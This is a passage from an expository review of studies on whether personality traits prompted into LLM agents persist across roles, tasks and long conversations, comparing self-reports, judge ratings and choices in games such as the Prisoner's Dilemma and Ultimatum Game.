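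A service role doesn't hide every personality, however. In *Enabling Trait-based Personality Simulation in Conversational LLM Agents*, Njifenjou, Sucal and colleagues (2025) prompted Llama 3.1 8B, a model from 2024, to handle customer questions in French. One profile was high in every trait but neuroticism, another was the exact opposite, and a third was moderate. Users rated their experience at 4.64 out of 5 with the first, 2.35 with the second and 4.52 with the third. They noticed the unpleasant agent, but all five of its traits were extreme at once, so we can't tell from these ratings which traits mattered.

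Users and judges also estimated each trait on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4o's mean squared error was 0.086 and the human raters' was 0.155. The human estimates were not much better than answering 0.5 every time, which would give an error of about 0.17 if the three profiles were equally common. When agents from other model families played the service role, GPT-4o's error rose to 0.212, so the result may not extend far beyond the model Njifenjou and colleagues started with.

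### A speaking style can outweigh the trait

The style instructions in the GPT-5.2 experiment had an even stronger effect on some traits. Within the chat role, style explained 63.8% of the variation in conscientiousness, while the personality prompt explained 6.5%. For agreeableness, the figures were 45.4% and 9.5%. The emotional style made agents without a prompted trait seem more agreeable, less conscientious and less calm. The rational style made them seem more conscientious but less extraverted and less open.

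Two published dialogues show how a style instruction would naturally lead a reader to infer different personalities. In both, an agent called Alice has no prompted trait and receives an ordinary opening question about what to discuss. With the emotional style, Alice confesses to weeks of loneliness, trembles while texting a sister and asks her partner to stay with her. With the rational style, she helps to schedule Monday's work and proposes ranking the tasks by deadline and impact, divided by effort. The style instruction changed the subject of the conversation as well as its wording.

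This doesn't mean that style generally has a stronger effect than personality. "As emotional as possible" is an extreme request about how to talk, whereas "kind" and "organized" had no intensifier and left the model to work out how such a person would talk. A stronger personality prompt might have changed their relative effects. For developers, the risk is that a harmless-looking line about tone can undo part of the personality description. The emotional style lowered expressed conscientiousness in chat, though not in the shop, even when the prompt asked for a highly conscientious agent.

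### How far to trust the ratings

To check the judge, Nagao and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini rate the English dialogues too. The correlations between the two judges were 0.90 for neuroticism, 0.82 for extraversion, 0.77 for conscientiousness, 0.76 for openness and 0.50 for agreeableness. The judges' average agreeableness scores for each combination still typically differed by only 0.30 points, one of the smallest differences. The correlation was probably low because nearly all the agents were agreeable, which left little variation in the scores. No people rated the dialogues, so this check would miss any bias the two judges share.

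The prompts also asked only for high levels of a trait, so the experiment can't show the difference between high and low prompts. If some salespeople had been prompted to be disagreeable, the prompt might have explained much more of the variation in agreeableness, since GPT-4o's users had noticed mainly the low prompt for that trait.

Role and task also changed together. The salesperson had a different job from the chat partner, a different topic and a definite goal, and all the shop dialogues came from one kind of shop. The Japanese results were broadly similar to the English ones, typically differing by 0.30 to 0.50 points, but rational salespeople with the neuroticism prompt seemed calmer in Japanese.

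### From small talk to a refund dispute

In *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, Bin Han, Deuksin Kwon and Jonathan Gratch prompted agents to be either high or low in one trait, whereas the GPT-5.2 experiment had no low prompts. Each agent did four tasks with a partner that had no prompted personality. In the first, the agent answered three casual questions, such as what it liked to do in its free time. In the second, it was a buyer demanding a refund from a seller who wanted a bad review removed. In the third, the two agents started with opposite rankings of five artworks and had to agree on the order in which to rescue them from a museum fire. In the fourth, the agent responded to someone in distress, for example after failing an exam again. The paper does not name the model that wrote the dialogues.

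The study's three methods for scoring text (word counts, a trained classifier and an LLM judge) generally found differences in the intended direction. The classifier separated agents with high-trait and low-trait prompts best in small talk and less well in the refund dispute and the museum task. The judge found the clearest differences in small talk and the museum task, and weaker ones in the dispute and the conversation with someone in distress. The classifier's and judge's results for the museum task may differ because only the judge was told what the task was.

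The average number of words per sentence shows the pattern in a form that needs no judge:

| Task | High extraversion | Low extraversion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small talk | 17.6 | 14.2 | 3.4 |
| Refund dispute | 15.5 | 14.0 | 1.5 |
| Museum fire | 16.0 | 14.0 | 2.0 |
| Person in distress | 16.8 | 14.5 | 2.3 |

The extraverted agents wrote longer sentences than the introverted agents in every task, but the gap in the refund dispute was less than half the gap in small talk. It narrowed almost entirely because the extraverted agents wrote shorter sentences in the dispute.

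Other word counts were almost identical across the four tasks. Positive emotion words scored 10.3 or 10.4 in every task for agents high in agreeableness, and 4.6 or 4.7 for agents low in it. This could mean that the trait was very stable, but the counts are weak evidence either way because some of them are odd. Leisure words were barely more frequent in conversations about free time than in an argument over a refund, and agents prompted to be high in neuroticism used fewer negative emotion words than those prompted to be low, the reverse of the usual pattern in people.

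The researchers also recorded whether the two agents reached agreement. Highly agreeable agents agreed in 90 per cent of the museum dialogues and 20 per cent of the refund disputes, compared with 70 and 0 per cent for disagreeable ones. The setting made a much larger difference than the prompt, but agreeable agents reached agreement more often in both settings. Every rate in the paper is a multiple of ten, which suggests about ten dialogues per condition. A difference of ten points may therefore reflect a single dialogue.

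### From surveys and essays to chat

Moving from a questionnaire or an essay to a conversation changes the task more. In *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025) tested five open models from 2024: three Llama 3 models, Qwen2.5 32B and Ministral 8B. They assigned each model a mood, a job, a political position or a combination of high and low Big Five traits. The models then answered surveys, wrote essays and social media posts, answered single questions, and took part in short conversations, replying twice in each. GPT-4o labelled the open answers, for example as "extrovert" or "introvert".

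They measured consistency with entropy, which shows how mixed a set of labels is. For a trait with two possible labels,

entropy = −[*p* log *p* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*)] / log 2,

where *p* is the share of answers with one of the labels. If all ten answers sound extraverted, the entropy is 0. If nine do, it is 0.47, and if only five do, it reaches its maximum of 1. Answers that GPT-4o labelled with low confidence counted as random.

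The models were most consistent in social media posts, surveys and essays, and least consistent when answering single questions. A second reply raised consistency slightly, probably because it gave the judge more text. In the surveys, essays and posts, models were more consistent about characteristics the prompt specified than about those it left open, but Reusens and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in single questions and conversations.

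This is an important warning, but entropy measures consistency, not success. An agent that is prompted to be disagreeable but is always polite gets a perfect 0. A strong default style also makes unprompted traits look consistent, and these models were cheerful, conscientious and agreeable unless prompted otherwise. The comparison pools moods, jobs, politics and personality, and people rarely reveal their politics when asked about their taste in music. The difference was therefore missing in chat partly because the questions gave the model no reason to express what the prompt described.

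Occupational roles also came with personality traits. In Qwen2.5's answers, every occupation except the economist came across as extraverted. A role can thus introduce an unprompted trait, and it may reinforce or oppose the prompted one.

### Inconsistency or adaptation

A developer could read these results as a failure to maintain the trait. The prompt asks for an open, curious agent, but the agent talks like an ordinary salesperson once it has something to sell. Its users never see the personality the developer specified, and a developer who saw only a good score in small talk would have missed the problem.

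Han, Kwon and Gratch argue instead that the agents' changes were coherent adjustments to the goals of each task, not random fluctuations. People's behavior also varies widely from one occasion to the next, as William Fleeson found, and the variation follows the situation. An extravert may be sociable among friends and assertive in a negotiation. On this view, an agent that is equally chatty at a party, in a refund dispute and with someone in distress would be an unrealistic portrayal of an extravert.

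Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, criticise that caricature in simulated populations, where language models stand in for survey respondents or citizens. They found that models with a fixed personality description behaved almost the same in every situation, while real people vary far more. In a study of Reddit users that they cite, 72 to 74 per cent of the variation in trait scores lay within individuals. The models' variation came closer to that of humans on all five traits when a separate step first chose an identity to suit the situation, such as parent or employee, and added it to the prompt.

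This finding does not necessarily contradict the salesperson results. The salesperson's prompt included an explicit role, and Harry and Feng's improved agents received something similar. Keeping the description fixed and then changing the topic may produce too little variation, while an explicit role may produce so much that the trait is hard to see.

Consistent changes in a model's traits don't show whether it is adapting its personality to the task or failing to maintain it. If a model slipped back into its default style whenever a task was demanding, its prompted traits would fade in every negotiation and return in every casual chat, just as predictably as if it were adapting. *Beyond Static Personas* (2026) found that questions on the same topic produced similar activity in the parts of a model associated with personality. That result also does little to settle the question, because the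 shared topic alone might explain the similarity.

### Comparing the order of agents across settings

Comparing agents with different target levels can distinguish the two readings. If the agents adapt, their talkativeness should rise or fall together and their order should stay the same, but if they lose the trait, they should become hard to tell apart. Psychologists call the first pattern rank-order consistency, and Mischel judged human traits by it.

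Suppose a researcher prompts four agents at different levels of extraversion and has readers rate their extraversion from 1 to 5, first in casual chat and then at a complaints desk. The table shows two possible results at the desk, using invented numbers.

| Target level | Casual chat | Desk, if agents adapt | Desk, if they lose the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 1.8 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Low | 2.9 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
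| High | 3.8 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| Very high | 4.6 | 3.1 | 2.3 |

The most extraverted agent becomes much quieter in both cases, but the rank correlation between chat and desk is 1 if the agents adapt and 0 if they lose the trait. Scores of 2.1, 2.2, 2.3 and 2.4 would also give a perfect correlation, but no user would notice such small differences, so the researcher also needs the high-low gap. Here, that gap falls from 2.8 points in chat to 1.6 at the desk if the agents adapt.

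Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) showed in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* that it is practical to test whether a trait holds across tasks, though they tested models' default behaviour and not prompted traits. They measured 318 features of what agents wrote and did in 27,803 records of their work, covering 80 models and 12 kinds of task. For each feature, they averaged each model's scores within a task, then correlated these averages between every pair of tasks that shared at least four models. The mean correlation had to be at least 0.3, and the feature also had to be stable within a task and distinguish between models. Only 79 features met all three requirements.

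A threshold of 0.3 is lenient because Mischel found a correlation of about that size for single human acts, and averages over many acts should correlate more strongly. To test a prompted trait, a researcher could replace the 80 models with copies of one model, each prompted to show a different level of the trait, and set a higher threshold.

No experiment on prompted traits in dialogue has done all of this. Han, Kwon and Gratch used only two levels, so the order could only hold or reverse. Extraverted agents wrote longer sentences than introverted ones in all four tasks, which favours adaptation, but the gap shrank. Without an unprompted agent in the same task, we can't tell whether the extraverted agents were adjusting to the dispute or returning to the default style. Nagao and colleagues included unprompted agents, but none prompted to be low in a trait.

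Agents can also keep their order on a trait while changing in ways that people don't. The available comparisons suggest that agents change in the same direction as people. People tend to become more conscientious when pursuing an achievement, and GPT-5.2 seemed more conscientious when buying or selling than when chatting. But a model could learn how salespeople talk from ordinary text, so it could reproduce this shift without preserving a prompted trait. A match with people is therefore convincing only if the agents also keep their order.

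The size of the shifts is harder to compare. In *PTCBENCH*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) told models including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o mini that they were, for example, in a bar, at work or recently divorced, and then gave them questionnaires. They estimate that changes of place affected the models much less than people, while life events affected some models far more. They describe the comparison with people as qualitative, and their averages are hard to reconcile with the changes of ten points or more that they report for some individual traits.

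The results for prompted traits are more useful. GPT-4o mini scored 55.1 out of a maximum of 60 on conscientiousness with a high prompt and 26.5 with a low one. Changing the location lowered the high score by about 1.6 points and raised the low one by about 1, so roughly nine-tenths of the gap remained. But this was a questionnaire, so the model only had to imagine being in a bar while it rated statements about itself, and did not have to respond to a customer's request.

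## Experiments on choices rather than words

A prompted trait may also affect what an agent decides. An agreeable person is more likely than a disagreeable one to give way in an argument, and a developer might expect the same of an agent prompted to be agreeable. Psychologists have standard tasks for observing such decisions, and researchers have adapted several to language models. Most are easy to score, because counting how often an agent changes its answer doesn't require a judge.

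### An agreeable agent and a user who disagrees

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, tested 12 models, ranging from small Llama and Qwen models to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model answered yes or no to a moral dilemma, then answered the same dilemma again after seeing a user's opinion, which was always the opposite of its first answer. The conformity score was the share of dilemmas on which the model switched to the user's side.

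The researchers compared agents given ordinary prompts, such as "You are a helpful assistant", with agents told to be, for example, "agreeable, supportive, compassionate". They phrased the personality instruction in three ways. The agents also filled in the BFI, so the researchers could measure the same prompt's effect on both self-report and behaviour.

To measure the two effects, the researchers used logistic regression, which estimates the probability that a case belongs to one of two groups. Here it estimated, from an agent's score, whether the agent had the agreeable prompt:

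log[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = *a* + *bz* + adjustments for other variables

In this formula, *p* is the probability that the agent had the agreeable prompt, *z* is its score in standard deviations above or below the average, and *a* is a constant. The coefficient *b* shows how strongly the score predicts whether the agent had the prompt. If *b* is 0, the scores are too similar to distinguish agents with the prompt from those without it.

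For self-reported agreeableness, *b* was between 3.6 and 4.4, depending on the prompt's phrasing. A score one standard deviation above average would raise the probability from 50 per cent to 97–99 per cent. For conformity, *b* was between −0.05 and 0.32, which would give a probability of 49–58 per cent. The highest *b* for conformity was statistically significant, so the prompt may have had a small effect with some phrasings.

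Similarly, a prompt for self-discipline raised the agent's ratings of its own self-regulation (coefficients of 2.2 to 2.9) but had no reliable effect on how many of 32 cards the agent chose to turn over in a gambling task (−0.14 to 0.20).

Han and colleagues conclude that prompts change how models describe themselves without producing consistent changes in behaviour. However, their prompts asked only for high agreeableness, which is close to the default style. A disagreeable agent might have differed much more from the default, as it did for users of the chatbots Zou and colleagues tested. Han and colleagues' instructions also asked for the most ethical answer, and an agreeable person can hold firm views on ethics.

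### Broad traits and single decisions

The main objection is that broad traits predict single behaviours poorly in people too. The correlation is usually no more than about 0.20, which is why psychologists average over many acts. Han and colleagues repeated each test 27 times per model, but repeating one task averages out only the randomness in the answers and doesn't show how an agreeable agent behaves in other situations.

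A rough calculation shows how much this objection can explain. If a prompt raised agreeableness by two standard deviations and the trait correlated with conformity at 0.20, conformity should rise by about 0.4 standard deviations. For coefficients this small, *b* is roughly the difference between the two groups in standard deviations, so the observed effects ranged from nothing to slightly less than this. The result is therefore less surprising than it seems when 4.4 is compared with 0.32.

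Several of the same researchers tested the objection directly in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), which compared the BFI with questions based on the Theory of Planned Behavior. According to this theory, people's actions come directly from their intentions, which depend on how they feel about the action, what they think others expect of them, and how much control they believe they have. The questions specify the behaviour and its setting. Where the BFI might ask whether respondents are cautious, these questions ask whether they intend to turn over cards carefully in this particular game. In people, intentions measured this way correlate with behaviour at about 0.47.

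The experiment used 11 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1, and four tasks. Two were versions of the conformity and card tasks. The third tested honesty by having the model answer factual questions and rate its confidence twice. The fourth tested implicit bias by having the model pair words with social groups. The questionnaire for each task had two versions describing opposite policies, such as judging independently or deferring to others when uncertain. The researchers then measured how closely the model's choices followed the policy it had just rated.

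When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, the specific questions predicted behaviour about as well as they do in people. The average correlation was 0.40 across the honesty, conformity and card tasks. The BFI predicted almost nothing on these tasks, with no trait's correlation above 0.07. The table shows the strongest set of specific questions for each task, with the questionnaire in the same conversation and in a separate one.

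| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Conformity | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

On the implicit bias task, models with stronger stated intentions to avoid bias produced more stereotyped pairings. Kocielnik and colleagues had expected this, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show it more. Including the task lowers the overall average from 0.40 to 0.25. Averages for individual models ranged widely, from 0.75 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose behavior tended to be the opposite of its earlier statements.

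The comparison puts the BFI at some disadvantage. The main experiment didn't prompt for any traits, and the runs of each model differed only in settings such as the random seed and a generic system prompt, so there was little real difference in personality for a BFI score to measure. The specific questions, by contrast, came in two versions that pointed in opposite directions. The near-zero correlations show that small fluctuations in a model's BFI scores don't predict its choices, but not what would happen if one agent were prompted for extremely high agreeableness and another for extremely low.

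### A stable tendency or a primed answer

The correlations for separate conversations help to explain why a self-report sometimes predicts behaviour. The model may have a stable tendency, perhaps from its training, that affects both the questionnaire and the task. If so, the two should still agree when the model completes them in separate conversations. Alternatively, answering the questionnaire may prime the next choice, because the model's statement that it intends to judge independently is still in the conversation. The agreement should then disappear when that statement is absent.

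When the questionnaire and the task were in separate conversations, most of the agreement between answers and behaviour remained for honesty, which suggests a stable tendency, but none remained for conformity. On conformity, the models gave fairly similar questionnaire answers in both arrangements (a correlation of 0.59), but their behaviour in one arrangement did not predict their behaviour in the other (−0.02). Models almost never gave in to the user after rating a policy of independent judgement in the same conversation, but several gave in 75 to 100 per cent of the time when the questionnaire was in a separate one. Qwen3 235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 changed the most. Only two of the 11 models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive correlation across all tasks when the conversations were separate.

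Persona prompts did not restore the agreement. Kocielnik and colleagues gave the models 30 short character descriptions, which made self-reports more consistent between conversations in 75 per cent of the combinations of model and task. But when the questionnaire was in a separate conversation, the correlation for conformity rose only from −0.07 to 0.09, and the correlation for honesty fell from 0.53 to 0.38. No model that had lost the correlation regained it. The characters differed in occupation and background as well as personality, so this is weaker evidence about Big Five prompts than the agreeableness experiment is.

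Priming makes it harder to tell whether a prompted trait lasts. Suppose a researcher interrupts the conversation about the tenant's deposit after five turns and asks the agent to rate how talkative it is. The agent answers 5, and its next replies are long and chatty. The prompt may still be working, or the agent may be following the answer it just gave. In the second case, the questionnaire has changed the behaviour the researcher wanted to observe, and without it the agent might have gone back to four numbered steps.

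BFI items may prime a model less than questions about a specific policy, but their near-zero correlations don't prove that they have no effect. If a questionnaire made the model more talkative by the same amount in every run, it would change the behaviour without creating any correlation. A researcher can avoid the problem by asking the questions in a copy of the conversation and continuing the original without them.

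### Advice that contradicts the self-report

The tasks that produce conformity scores and card counts are very different from what most users ask of a chat agent. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) introduces a more natural test called STAR, in which models give advice in their own words. It tests models' default dispositions, not prompted traits, and covers empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness instead of the Big Five.

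The researchers reworded statements from psychological questionnaires as advice. For example, a statement about putting oneself in another person's shoes when upset became a recommendation to do so. A model then wrote scenarios in which a user has to choose between an action that fits the statement and one that goes against it. Three people checked each scenario, which left 2,262, and ten more people chose the action they preferred. The 25 models had to recommend one action, and Gemini 3 Flash identified which one they had chosen. Its labels matched the researchers' own in all 100 cases they checked.

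In one scenario, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland but hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. All ten people preferred to wait, while Grok 4 recommended booking immediately.

Taubenfeld and colleagues compared models' self-reports with their recommendations using only scenarios on which people were divided, so that a model couldn't do well just by following an obvious social norm. Every model rated its own tendency to recommend impulsive behaviour below the midpoint of a seven-point scale, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half of the time. This contrast alone is not decisive, because the midpoint of a rating scale is not equivalent to half of a set of scenarios. But the self-reports also often failed to predict which models would give more impulsive advice than others, and that comparison doesn't depend on where the midpoint lies.

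STAR derives each scenario from a statement that the model rated, which removes much of the gap between broad questions and specific behaviour. The breadth of the questionnaire is therefore less likely to explain the mismatch between the model's ratings and its behaviour. The mismatch still doesn't show how well a model would follow a prompt to be impulsive.

### Games in which the prompt changed the choice

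Some experiments with prompted traits have found large effects on decisions. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in Large Language Model agents*, Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues (2026) had GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5 play ten-round games of the Prisoner's Dilemma against simple programmed opponents. In each round, the two players decide at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

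The prompt gave the agent a score from 1 to 5 on each Big Five trait. The researchers set one trait to 1 or 5 and kept the others at the levels the model had reported for itself. With agreeableness at 1, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated with any opponent, even when cooperating would have earned more points. One opponent, tit-for-tat, cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Against it, constant defection earns 14 points over ten rounds and constant cooperation earns 30.

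Setting agreeableness to 5 also increased cooperation, but GPT-4o then cooperated more with opponents that exploited it and had its lowest average payoff. GPT-5 was more careful with such opponents. The other four traits had little effect on either model.

This result can be reconciled with the conformity experiment. The three models rated their own agreeableness at 4.15 to 4.31, so a target of 5 meant an increase of less than one point, while a target of 1 meant a decrease of more than three. Han and colleagues tested only the smaller change. The choice in the game is also unusually easy to derive from the prompt, since cooperation is part of what agreeableness means. Inferring defection from low agreeableness takes about as little interpretation as inferring a 5 on a questionnaire from "extremely talkative".

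The human results are less consistent. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026) cites one study in which agreeableness strongly predicted cooperation in a repeated game. In another, low neuroticism and high openness predicted people's decisions, but only when they played for real money.

Zakazov, Boronski and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Social Alignment*, tested choices that are harder to infer from a trait's name. They used the same nine-level adjective prompts as Serapio-García and colleagues, and questionnaire scores followed the prompts in every model. In one test, the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split $10, and neither player gets anything if the other rejects the offer. The seven models, all from 2024 or earlier, generally accepted more offers when prompted to be more agreeable, which matches how agreeableness affects people's choices. More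 open people also tend to accept unfair offers, but models prompted to be more open rejected more of them. Acceptance rarely rose or fell steadily from one prompted trait level to the next.

The other test was a version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which an experimenter orders a "teacher" to give a "learner" increasingly strong electric shocks. The model continued a story about a teacher with a given personality, and a judge model decided whether the teacher had stopped. The table shows the average shock level at which the teacher stopped across 50 runs per condition.

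| Model | Least agreeable | No personality | Most agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33.9 | 29.4 | 5.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 35.4 | 33.4 | 24.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.1 | 24.6 | 15.4 |

Prompting for agreeableness had a very large effect on GPT-4o. When prompted to be most agreeable, GPT-4o always stopped in the teacher role before the learner began pounding on the wall. Prompts for high or low conscientiousness made no significant difference. By contrast, in a human study that Zakazov and colleagues cite, participants who were more agreeable or more conscientious gave stronger shocks.

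Zakazov and colleagues count the agreeableness result as a failure to match human behaviour, which matters if the agents stand in for research participants. For a developer, it is less clearly a failure. An agreeable teacher has to disappoint either the experimenter or the learner, and GPT-4o's teachers apologised and showed concern for the learner, which most people would consider agreeable. The same ambiguity affects the moral dilemmas, where supporting the user may mean opposing someone else in the story. The model was also writing about a character in the third person, so the result shows how it predicts an agreeable teacher would act, which may differ from how it would act as an agent with that prompt.

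### Changing the words without changing the choice

An agent can also follow a personality prompt in its wording while its decision stays the same. In *When artificial minds negotiate*, Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2026) had 17 open models, with up to 20 billion parameters, play the Ultimatum Game with €40 and explain each decision. The prompts set one of five levels of the Dark Factor, a general tendency to pursue one's own interests at other people's expense. The Dark Factor is close to the opposite of agreeableness, though it is not itself a Big Five trait.

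Agents that made the offer chose between an equal split and keeping €32 for themselves, which left €8 for the other player. Equal offers fell from 91 per cent with the least selfish prompt to 17 per cent with the most selfish. Among people grouped by their questionnaire scores, they fell from 90 to 34 per cent. Agents that received the €8 offer could accept it or leave both players with nothing. They accepted 69 per cent of the time at the lowest level of selfishness, 92 per cent at the middle level and 75 per cent at the highest. The prompt explained 37 per cent of the variation in offers but only 4 per cent of the variation in acceptance.

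The explanations changed much more consistently. Mentions of "fairness" fell from 89 per cent of explanations at the lowest level to 9 per cent at the highest, and mentions of "gain" rose from 30 to 73 per cent. The shift was steady in both roles, including among agents whose decisions hardly changed.

Ferraz and colleagues suggest that personality has less influence when the payoffs are explicit, and that training may hold the models to a default choice. Another, simpler reason may be that a selfish agent can accept €8 because it is better than nothing, while a kind one can accept because refusing would leave the other player with nothing. When the researchers rewrote the prompts for five models to spell out what each level meant for the payoffs, which came close to naming the choice, the correlation between selfishness and acceptance rose from −0.29 to 0.46.

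The conformity task cannot capture this kind of difference. If allowed a full reply, an agreeable agent might tell the user that the dilemma is hard and that their view makes sense, but that it would still answer no. Most readers would rate that reply as agreeable, but the task allows only the word "no" and counts the agent as not conforming. An agent may sound agreeable throughout a conversation without ever conforming, or conform every time but do so curtly. Kocielnik and colleagues accept that persona prompts reliably change the text a model writes, and limit their claim to its choices.

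Whether an agent's words or its choices matter more depends on its job. A tutor prompted to be agreeable should be kind about a wrong answer without accepting it as correct, so a low conformity score would be desirable. For an agent that negotiates with a landlord for a tenant, the developer has to check the decisions as well as the tone, since a prompt meant to make its messages courteous might also lead it to accept the first offer.

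## Repeated ratings over the course of a conversation

Most of the experiments described so far score an agent once, after a conversation or a decision. Checking whether the tenant's talkative adviser is still talkative ten messages later requires ratings at several points in the conversation. The best repeated ratings available are of a clinical persona, not a Big Five trait.

### Eighteen turns with an ADHD persona

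*Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) prompted seven models to speak as adults with different levels of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The high-intensity prompt describes someone who often loses focus, leaves projects unfinished, misses deadlines and interrupts people. The moderate prompt describes someone who sometimes does these things, and the low-intensity prompt describes someone who rarely does. A fourth group of agents had no persona. The researchers wrote each persona in three formats: a prose description, a reworded version of it, and a set of scores out of 7.

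Each agent described a typical workday to another model instructed to ask simple, open questions and offer no opinions. At turns 6, 12 and 18, the agent completed the self-report form of a standard adult ADHD questionnaire. Three LLM judges (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT 5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro) used the conversation to complete the matching observer form, without seeing the persona prompt. Scores on both forms range from 0 to 36. The table shows the averages from 1,370 conversations.

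| Persona | Measure | Turn 6 | Turn 12 | Turn 18 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Self-report | 28.2 | 28.4 | 28.4 | +0.20 |
| High | Observers | 17.5 | 15.3 | 14.0 | −3.50 |
| Moderate | Self-report | 16.8 | 17.1 | 16.8 | 0.00 |
| Moderate | Observers | 13.2 | 11.7 | 10.8 | −2.40 |
| Low | Self-report | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.94 | +0.18 |
| Low | Observers | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.29 | +0.19 |
| None | Self-report | 14.9 | 15.2 | 15.3 | +0.40 |
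| None | Observers | 1.38 | 1.52 | 1.79 | +0.41 |

Agents with the high-intensity persona described themselves the same way on the questionnaire throughout the conversation, but observers rated the persona a fifth lower at turn 18 than at turn 6.

The persona was still easy to see at the end. The high-low gap in observer ratings shrank from 17.4 to 13.7 points, so nearly four-fifths of it remained. Observer ratings also became more varied among agents with the high-intensity persona. Their standard deviation grew from 2.5 to 3.9 points, so some conversations lost much more of the persona than the average suggests.

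The stable self-report is limited evidence of how the agent talks, because the agent can still answer from the persona prompt at every checkpoint. In a later paper, the same researchers argue that answers also stay consistent on items that share no wording with the prompt, which they think suggests that the model maintains a coherent picture of the persona. But a model could work out each answer afresh from the prompt, and it would then give the same answers at turns 6 and 18 however it had talked in between.

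### Differences between models

The decline varied widely between models. The next table shows the observer ratings for the high-intensity persona, with the change for the moderate persona in the last column.

| Model | Turn 6, high | Turn 18, high | Change, high | Change, moderate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19.7 | 18.4 | −1.3 | +0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.3 | 18.7 | −1.6 | −0.7 |
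| DeepSeek V3.2 | 15.0 | 11.9 | −3.1 | −2.3 |
| Grok 4.1 | 15.9 | 12.4 | −3.5 | −2.9 |
| GPT OSS 120B | 17.1 | 12.7 | −4.4 | −3.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.6 | 11.8 | −4.8 | −3.6 |
| GPT 5.1 | 17.5 | 12.0 | −5.5 | −4.7 |

The two models that expressed the persona most strongly at turn 6 also had the smallest declines, so regression to the mean doesn't fully explain the drop. The format of the prompt mattered less. Ratings of the high-intensity persona fell by 4.0 points when the prompt was in prose and by 2.7 when it used scores out of 7.

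Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues also estimated how much of the variation in scores came from each part of the design. They modelled each score as a sum,

score = overall mean + persona + model + prompt format + conversation + turn + remainder,

and calculated the share of the variance that belonged to each term.

| Source of variation | Self-report | Observers |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | 90.8% | 80.3% |
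| Conversation | 5.5% | 5.7% |
| Model | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| Prompt format | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| Turn | 0.0% | 1.3% |
| Remainder | 2.6% | 6.9% |

The 1.3 per cent share understates the effect of time because the turn term is a single shift that applies to every persona alike. Ratings fell for the high and moderate personas but rose slightly for the other two groups, which had almost no room to fall, so these changes partly cancel out. A decline specific to one persona ends up mostly in the remainder. The persona's own share is also very large because the prompts ranged from almost no symptoms to many.

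### How far to trust the judges

To check the LLM judges, the researchers had five psychologists with master's degrees rate 20 workday narratives without knowing which persona had produced them. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which reaches 1 when raters give identical scores. The correlation was 0.92 among the psychologists, 0.87 among the LLM judges, and 0.95 between the two groups' average ratings.

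This is a better check than most studies of LLM judges include, but it covers the easiest part of the task. The narratives came from a separate experiment in which each agent wrote one text, with no further conversation. They ranged from low to high intensity, which makes agreement easier, and only two of the seven models wrote them. With 20 texts, the 95 per cent confidence interval for agreement between psychologists and judges is 0.57 to 0.99.

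No psychologist rated the later parts of a conversation, where the judges agreed least. The judges' agreement fell from 0.83 at turn 6 to 0.75 at turn 12 and 0.69 at turn 18. Some of this drop is expected, because the agreement coefficient falls when the agents being rated become more alike, even if the judges are as accurate as before. Random disagreement can't explain why the average rating went down, but a shared bias could, for example if all three judges gave lower ratings to longer conversations.

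The judges also differed in severity. Over the whole experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the high-intensity persona an average of 19.0, Gemini 3 Pro 17.8 and GPT 5.1 10.0. The observer scores are therefore more useful for comparing checkpoints than as absolute levels.

The same experiment shows why a comparison with an unprompted agent is necessary. Across 344 narratives, agents with no persona rated their own ADHD symptoms at 14.7 on average, not far below the 18.5 that agents with the moderate persona gave themselves. Observers rated the unprompted agents at 2.2 and the moderate ones at 15.6. Compared with no persona, the high-intensity prompt raised the observer score by 17.8 points and the self-report by 14.3. The self-report therefore overstated how ADHD-like the default style was, and it also did not show the later decline.

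### Whether the topic moved on

An agent can show forgetfulness only if it comes up in the conversation. The opening request asked the agent to describe a whole workday, including moments of distraction and frustration, but later questions might have moved the conversation to lunch or the journey home. Observers would then see fewer symptoms even if the agent's manner hadn't changed. The researchers acknowledged this possibility and tested it in a follow-up.

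In *LLM-Based Educational Simulation*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) had agents play students talking to a friend about school. In half of the conversations, Gemini 3.1 Pro played the friend and asked whatever questions seemed natural. In the other half, the friend's side consisted of nine fixed messages. These introduced a long explanation by the teacher, group work and homework in random order, and followed each situation with the same two requests to say more. The judges rated turns 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9 separately, so an early reply could not influence a late score. The agents completed the questionnaire in a copy of the conversation, which kept their answers from priming later replies.

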